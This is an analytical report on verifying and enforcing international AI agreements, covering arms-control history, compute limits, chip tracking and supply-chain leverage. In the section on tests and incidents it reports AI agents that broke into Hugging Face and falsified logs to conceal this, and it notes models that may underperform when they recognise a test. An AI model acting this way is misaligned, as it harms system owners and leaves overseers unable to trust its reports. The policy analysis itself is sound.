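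The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme had existed.

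More than 14 years had passed since the convention took effect, which is far too long for a repeated game to sustain compliance. With the invented payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8) and one-year periods, censure would have to reduce a violator's payoff by about 207 to deter a breach that stayed hidden for 14 years, while keeping the promise forever is worth only 15.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were still making them. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show this was false.

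Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. It would have required governments to declare their main biological facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The objection was partly self-interested, but verification was also technically difficult, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. The convention gained a small support unit in 2006. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, but many do not.

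Some people think the ban has still been valuable. Nearly every state has joined it, and no government openly claims a right to have biological weapons. The Soviet Union went to great expense to hide its programme, which suggests that it feared exposure. A military that must hide a weapon also has trouble training with it or threatening anyone with it. The opposing view is that most armed forces never wanted germs that act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect their own side. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, which supports this view.

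Both explanations are probably partly true, and we cannot tell from the record how much each mattered. An unverified promise about AI might also have some effect if the norm was the main reason states held back. If the main reason was that the weapons were unattractive, we can learn little from the convention about technology that the leading powers regard as essential.

Governments can also use an unverified ban against each other. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes and asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour. A body with its own inspectors might have settled the matter with evidence.

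### Suspending and expelling members

Regional organisations have used exclusion more often than global ones. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2000, over the war in Chechnya, and again in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia then stopped attending, and in 2017 it stopped paying its contribution to the Council's budget. In 2019 the Assembly restored the delegation's rights, although Russia still held Crimea. A member that provides much of a body's money can evidently make its suspension costly for the others.

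The Council of Europe expelled Russia three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war continued. Six months later Russia also ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. People in Russia could no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about abuses committed after that, although cases against Russia had recently made up about a quarter of the court's pending cases. The court had never controlled Russian policy, but Russia had often paid the compensation it ordered. The expulsion meant that the other members no longer sat beside a government at war with one of them, but they also gave up what influence the court still had over Russia.

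The African Union suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon after coups between 2020 and 2023, but suspension did not restore the overthrown government in any of them. The union did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the late president's son without following the constitution. Such exceptions weaken the deterrent, because officers planning a coup can hope that the union will make an exception for them too.

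Neighbours can add material penalties, with mixed results. In 2017 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent troops to the border of the Gambia, whose president had lost an election and refused to leave, and he went into exile within days. After officers seized power in Niger in 2023, ECOWAS closed borders with the country, froze its assets and threatened to invade, but the officers stayed in power. Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, along with Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments. The Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal, which was willing to use force, whereas Niger is large and had the other two military governments as allies.

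ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, was more cautious with Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021. That April the army's leader met the other governments and agreed to a plan that called for talks, humanitarian aid and an end to violence, but the army largely ignored it. ASEAN then stopped inviting the army's leaders to summits and later gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines, but it did not suspend the country's membership. It kept a channel open for aid and visits by envoys, but this did not stop the fighting either.

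An AI body would lose more by expelling a member it depended on for information. The expelled state would stop reporting incidents and admitting visitors just when the other members had most reason to worry about it.

### Why monitoring is hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman think states refuse to open their territory to inspection because monitoring good enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival how to win a war. In their view, fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain arms races, since a state that intends to comply could prove it by allowing inspection, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

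In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watcher can offer concessions in return for compliance and withdraw them if it discovers a breach. The main quantities are:

- p is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapons within one period.
- q is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and therefore the most that the watcher can offer.
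- G is the value of the new weapons to the arming state, compared with what it gets if the watcher punishes it.
- i is the cost of the effort, and d is the discount factor, as before.

The arming state will not cheat secretly if

d × [p + q × (1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − i

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose, either because the watcher detects the effort or because the weapons appear. The right side is what the state can expect to gain. The watcher has to detect a larger share of efforts if the state can arm faster in secret. For example, if d = 0.9, S = 10, G = 40 and i = 0.5, the watcher needs to detect at least 27 per cent of efforts in each period when p is 10 per cent, and 68 per cent when p is 20 per cent.

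This condition sets a minimum level of monitoring. A second condition sets a maximum, because the watcher may learn so much about the other side's defences that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal. If the arming state could safely allow a detection rate of at most 50 per cent, a deal would be possible in the first example but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the watcher would discover a breach immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. This also applies to a weapon that would give its owner a decisive advantage. The prospect of a decisive lead in AI therefore makes good monitoring more necessary but does not by itself rule out an agreement.

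The table summarises the evidence that Coe and Vaynman offer.

| Weapons to be limited | Could rivals see a breach without help? | What inspections might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | Yes | No inspections needed | Treaty |
| Land and air forces between the world wars | No | British and American military weaknesses | No general agreement |
| American and Soviet strategic missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | No inspections needed | Agreement |
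| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No, the launchers were mobile | Little, after negotiators redesigned the inspections | Treaty |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991 to 2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No lasting deal, then war |

Land and air forces were hard to limit because conscripts could return to the army quickly and factories could switch from building civilian aircraft to military ones. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept inspectors at home because they would have revealed how few arms it had. France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing the promise.

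In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final plan gave inspectors continuous access to one production site and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. To check that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that protected him. At the same time, the United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies among the inspectors. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he no longer had any.

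Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases were, but not how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented. The trade-off was also not the only factor. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all as a question that comes before verification.

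The theory explains the Washington Naval Treaty well, except for the warships' hidden excess weight. It also fits the failure of the 2001 protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the American government thought would expose too much sensitive information while detecting too few violations. It explains the convention itself less well, because states signed it although nobody could monitor compliance. Many probably signed because they expected to give up very little, and the Soviet Union probably signed because it did not intend to comply.

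Coe and Vaynman's theory does not explain the League's failure over Manchuria or the coups, because outsiders saw those breaches immediately. They assume that the state that detects a breach is also the one it threatens, and that it will respond. In a large organisation, most members can see a breach without being threatened by it, and each would prefer to leave the response to another member.

Monitoring an AI agreement would cause the fewest problems where signs of a breach are visible from outside, or where inspectors could check one thing without learning others. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could help by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report breaches and keep out spies, and the Iraqi inspections showed how easily that trust can be lost.

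### When restraint held

The Washington treaty restrained its members as long as other states could detect a breach early, a rival could respond by building more ships, and each government preferred saving money to an arms race. Japan's preferences changed first, and better monitoring would not have prevented that. Outsiders could not see the Soviet biological programme. In Manchuria, the countries that could have responded had too little at stake to do so.

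In 1930 Greece and Turkey, which could not afford a naval race, agreed to give each other six months' notice of any new warship. They set up no inspections, and the pact kept working after other agreements had collapsed. Advance notice of large AI training runs might be similarly easy to agree on, although it would not limit anyone.

Detecting breaches of an arms agreement was not enough when the governments responsible for responding disliked the available penalty. After the First World War, Allied commissions inspected Germany and measured its breaches of the Treaty of Versailles's arms limits quite accurately, but they could only report what they found. If diplomacy failed, the Allies could occupy German territory. Britain often thought this excessive, and the Allies increasingly ignored the breaches instead. A body that can recommend small, graduated responses may therefore deter more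 breaches than one with only a drastic penalty.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that the treaties with the most elaborate inspections were violated most. It attributed this to how the treaties came about, since victors imposed strict inspections on defeated states that wanted to escape the limits, while states that had negotiated freely mostly complied. If that is right, the finding doesn't show that inspection is harmful, but it does suggest that states may try to escape AI rules that more powerful states impose on them. But negotiated treaties may have done well partly because governments negotiated only about things they were willing to give up, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

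That choice of subject is the main reason to be cautious about all these cases. The naval powers limited battleships and left aircraft alone, so their success shows what is possible with the weapons that are easiest to count. Histories also concentrate on conspicuous failures such as Manchuria. If a weak body discouraged an invasion or a weapons programme before it began, there may be no record of it. According to the American study, the interwar pacts can supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance".

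The large data centres used for frontier AI are, like battleships, expensive and slow to build, but the software inside them is as hard to judge from outside as the contents of a vaccine factory. A compact that limited only data centres would be easier to monitor than one that limited what AI systems can do, but it would also be more likely to shift competition elsewhere.

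## Detecting a breach in AI development

A body can censure a member only if enough other members believe the alleged conduct took place. A body that has no right to demand an inspection depends on what governments and companies report, what outsiders can observe and what insiders reveal. The table shows what such a body might learn about five commitments that a frontier AI compact could contain. The delays it lists are rough estimates, because governments have no experience of verifying such commitments.

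| Commitment | Observable sign | Main sources | Likely delay | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit on training | Large data centres, chip purchases, power use | Satellite images, chip sales and electricity records, declarations | Months for a new large site, perhaps years for a hidden one | Small sites look ordinary, and large ones have lawful uses |
| Testing before release | A release without a test report | Companies' reports, access that companies give to testers | Days for a missing report, months for a false one | The tested model may differ from the released one |
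| Incident reporting | Harm to outsiders | Victims, companies' reports, whistleblowers | Days if there is an outside victim, otherwise perhaps never | Silence may mean no incident or no report |
| Limits on research | Publications, hiring, unexplained improvements in models | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Months to years | Many experiments need few chips |
| Limits on internal use | Almost none outside the company | Company logs, whistleblowers, voluntary inspection | Months to years | A company cannot easily prove that its logs are complete |

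### Finding the computers

A compute limit gives outsiders the most evidence to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, says a verifier must check both that declared uses of AI chips are true and within the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses at known or hidden sites. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so thorough monitoring of known sites achieves little if a hidden site would escape notice.

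The paper describes six methods that could each provide evidence for both parts. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods need access to data centres, and a determined state could probably get round them until engineers substantially improve them. A body that cannot compel inspections could use them only where a member volunteered. Intelligence depends least on the suspect's cooperation.

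*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, and satellite images are unlikely to show which of them contain AI chips. Owners would register every chip and its location, and inspectors would visit to count a random sample.

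Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. An operator could keep a record of each job, and the inspectors could repeat parts of it in a data centre that both sides trusted to check whether the results matched. Another option is to restrict the data connections between small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they review need years of development, but that physical inspections could often take their place. A body that cannot insist on inspections could not rely on that substitute.

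Any register of AI chips would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it had looked only for large facilities.

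### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide compute control into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. For each policy they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute level below which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. New chips are easier to follow because few firms make them, and monitoring a chip at a known site does not get much harder when the site is small.

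The next table applies this to a limit on training. It gives each site's computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The times are calculated for chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The lower limit, 10^24 operations, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban larger training runs. Some models had already exceeded it when the draft appeared. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27.

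| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large power and cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

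A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore break the stricter limit in three days but would need eight years to break the looser one. The stricter limit may be safer in theory, but it requires the verifier to find sites that look like any other commercial building.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. If a state is hiding them, they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public information, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

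Compute limits become harder to verify every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. To keep a given ability out of reach, a compact's members would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and it would eventually cover sites too small to find. Advances in distributed training, which lets separate data centres work on the same model, make this worse. Verification could fail after some years even if every member had behaved well. Baker and colleagues accept that limits of this kind probably cannot last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

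### Harder than warships, easier than germs

A data centre that trains a forbidden model can look exactly like one that serves customers, and the same chips may do both in one week, so even a perfect photograph of the building would not show whether there had been a breach. Breaches were easier to detect among the naval powers of the 1920s. A battleship had only one purpose, and no improvement in design would have let a navy build one hidden in a warehouse, so anyone who saw an extra hull had found a breach.

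Biological weapons are even harder to detect, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample. Large-scale AI training, by contrast, needs thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI and find that compute is the easiest to account for, because it is specialised and bulky. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses.

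Hiding a large site also requires more accomplices. A state might put one under water, for example, although according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training. Few companies have experience with such construction, so their employees would be obvious people for an intelligence service to approach.

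### Tests and incidents

When companies have promised to test models before release, everyone can see within days if one has published no test report, because releases are public. Checking that a report is true is much harder. According to Scher and Thiergart, an outside tester must be sure they have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must be effective.

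Technology may help with the first two problems. In confidential computing, both parties put encrypted material into a protected part of a chip, which runs only an agreed program and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Better hardware would not solve the problem of effectiveness. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but poor performance by the model may only mean that the testers prompted it in the wrong way or that it recognised the test.

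Incident reporting depends even more on the company's honesty, unless the incident harms somebody else. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal what they had done. If agents did the same thing inside their developer's own network, there would be no outside victim, and another government would probably hear of it only from the company or a whistleblower. The company itself might not know.

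The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's companies supply the necessary information. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some states do. The federal AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies.

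The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It also has no means of verification (War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026)). A government that stayed silent about an incident would therefore run little risk. Until both sides agree on a threshold, that government could also say the incident was not serious enough to report.

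### Research and internal use

Limits on research would be the hardest of the five to verify, except perhaps for limits on internal use. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the technical innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s provides. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world. But some important ideas show their value only in large experiments, which are easier to notice.

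The paper catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, five with the use of declared chips, and three with stopping the spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data. Several are not verification in the usual sense, such as having leaders announce that secret research is a serious offence. Scher ranks the mechanisms by informal judgement. For secret projects, the paper rates whistleblowers and intelligence most highly. For declared organisations, it favours automated review of their code and their AI systems' activity, which would pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector.

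A secret laboratory would probably want to borrow a large, monitored data centre to apply what it had discovered, so reviewing the training methods used there is one of the more promising ways to detect a breach. Reviewers who saw an unfamiliar method could ask where it came from. A released model that was much better than its declared compute and known methods could explain would also justify an inquiry. Neither sign proves a breach, and both appear only after the research has succeeded.

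Whistleblowers are valuable because developing frontier AI has required many people, any of whom might report a breach. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A programme could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a body without enforcement powers collects no penalties, so its members would have to fund the rewards. A government could also reduce the risk of whistleblowing by confining a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, which will become easier as AI systems do more of the research.

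The same trend makes internal use important. A company could keep its best model unreleased and use thousands of copies to build the next one. This would be hard to detect, because no customer would see the model and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend giving governments and the public more information about automated AI research. Many companies already run programs that scan their models' work for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list. Proving to an outsider that the scan covered every copy would be much harder. Members of a compact could therefore learn whether a company had a policy on internal use much sooner than they could learn whether the company was following it.

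### Who judges the evidence

Much of this evidence will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to it in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers and, finally, partial penalties. A body without compulsory inspection can take only the first step by itself. It could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, but it should be careful about inferring anything worse, since Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he had no banned weapons left to hide.

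A government that has intercepted a message or recruited an engineer may be certain of a breach but unable to reveal how it knows. Its allies may believe it anyway, but other members would have only the word of the accused country's main rival. Chip records or an inspector's measurements would persuade more members, because they could examine the evidence themselves.

The judges must also decide who committed the breach. If a company trains a forbidden model on rented computers, the government may have ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing. Baker and colleagues propose that cloud providers and governments be required to report violations on their premises or territory, so that failure to report would suggest complicity. The rule would give governments a reason to watch their companies, but a failure to report would not show whether a government had hidden the violation or failed to notice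 it.

### When the accused has a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention has produced a long dispute over attribution. Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction. Inspections later indicated that its declarations had been incomplete and inaccurate, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. When chemical attacks continued, fact-finders from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, had authority to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

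In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for four of the six attacks it investigated. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in 2017, as Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* recounts. In 2018 the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto, voted by a majority of more than two-thirds to create a new investigation team. The team reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General (OPCW, 2019).

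The team's first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. Its evidence included flight data and remnants of a sarin bomb, which closely matched samples from Syria's declared stockpile. Syria called the team illegitimate. The members suspended Syria's vote a year later, four years after the attacks. In *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, Becker-Jakob (2019) had welcomed the team as a step in the right direction but observed that nobody had yet held the perpetrators to account.

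Majority voting got around the veto, though very slowly by the standards of AI development. The investigators also had physical evidence that tied the weapon to one government. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a registered chip found at an undeclared site.

The draft treaty on superintelligence is much faster but protects the accused more. A government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft says its council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members and can find a state in breach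 by majority vote, as it did with Iran in June 2025.

The drafters expect both countries to continue their own intelligence work, and would let a state act on credible evidence without the council's prior approval. If the council could not agree, each country would in effect judge the other. This may be the most that either would accept, but it leaves third countries without an impartial finding to base a censure on.

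The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. Any member can demand one at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Yet Scher notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal what its intelligence services know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

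## Who controls the AI supply chain and what pressure it allows

Even a proven breach has few consequences for a government unless another state imposes them. For frontier AI, the most obvious penalty is to stop selling chips to the offending country, which a supplier state can do without the approval of any international body. Such enforcement by members could give a weak compact some of the force it lacks. But the supplier states also compete in AI, and the strongest of them, the United States, would be the hardest to punish this way.

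### From magnets to models

Firms in several countries contribute to every AI chip. The table lists the main stages, with published shares from 2025 or 2026 where they exist. The rare earth figures are from the International Energy Agency and are for 2024.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home states | Share or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | China Northern Rare Earth, China Rare Earth Group | China | 91% of refining, 94% of permanent magnets |
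| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of the most advanced type |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC has about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | South Korea, United States | 62%, 21% and 17% of shipments |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC packages most of the leading AI chips |
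| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China | Nvidia chips supply over 60% of AI compute |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, SpaceX | United States | About 70% of AI compute is in the United States, 15% in China |
| Model access | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | Best American model scores 65 on one index, best Chinese model 47 |

ASML is the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). TSMC uses these machines to make chips that Nvidia and other American firms design. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and a packaging plant must join the two. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the finished product. The fabrication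 share in the table is from the market research firm TrendForce and the memory shares are from Counterpoint Research, both for the second quarter of 2025.

The figures for data centres are less certain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that imply a roughly fivefold American lead over China. *China’s AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) puts the lead at about sixteenfold. The estimates are about a year apart and probably count different things. The model scores come from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware), which compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

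China dominates only the first stage of the supply chain. Manufacturers use rare earth metals in the magnets of motors, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. When China began requiring export licences for several of these metals in April 2025, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan ran short of magnets within about two months.

In chips China is much weaker. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary, cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips China's main foundry, SMIC, makes with its 7-nanometre process work, against 90 per cent at TSMC. At those rates SMIC has to process about three and a half times as much silicon to get the same number of good chips. Memory is another constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its entire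 domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. At present Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates these constraints. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on its buildings, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that it holds about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.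 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, and if that continues it will more than quadruple by then.

### Seeing and denying

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a central position in an economic network gives a state power. Many networks have a few hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained data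 from SWIFT to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to exclude Iranian banks.

A state can exploit a hub only if it has the laws and officials to do so, and the United States has both. Its export controls cover American goods and some foreign goods made with American technology, so they can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and bought by a data centre in Malaysia.

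Requiring suppliers to ask who will use their chips could help a compact that has no inspectors, because suppliers would collect much of the information a verifier would want. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks of this kind, the US government cannot know how China is using its compute. But the information goes to the US government, which may withhold it or publish only the parts that suit US interests.

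Cutting off a company's access to chips can reduce what American officials are able to learn about it. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves contracts, invoices and shipping records that those officials can ask for. If they cut off its access and it moves to Huawei chips in China, it stops producing those records.

### How the United States uses its position

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The department had long controlled shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still use the same chips over the internet in another country. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is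 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the rule addresses obvious loopholes. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading its chips over several sites. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to describe its checks on customers, the law treats the supplier as knowing about a forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator with chips already abroad needs permission if it later starts to rent them out in a restricted way.

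A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. American-owned buyers are exempt, but their purchases must appear in monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department may also punish governments that have broken no agreement on AI. If they tolerate evasion, it may, for instance, restrict imports from their countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

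The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. Foreign firms have acted without waiting for a court ruling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites press reports that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause chip shipments to several Chinese companies under a different part of the rule, which covers foundries and packagers.

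China can still buy some American chips directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, an older model, is the most advanced chip it can buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under terms dating from January 2026, shipments may not exceed half the number that American customers buy, an American laboratory must test the chips, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff on the way to China.

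Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes an odd result of this ceiling. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending import approval from China's government, which has restricted imports because it wants companies to use domestic processors. A cut-off therefore threatens China less than its companies' demand for Nvidia chips would suggest.

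The Netherlands has resisted American pressure over lithography. ASML does not sell EUV machines to China but still sells some less advanced ones there. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt restrictions as strict as the American ones, including on servicing machines that Chinese factories already have. The Dutch government formally rejected it in November. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China entirely. China provided roughly 30 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. The Dutch had already accepted controls on the most important machines, so the dispute is over how much further the restrictions should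 go and whether the US Congress should decide that.

The United States has also used export controls at the last stage of the chain. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Foreign customers that relied on those models had to do without them for almost three weeks. The episode showed that the US government can stop a leading American developer within days. No other government has that power, so a compact would have to persuade the United States to use it.

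### What a cut-off does

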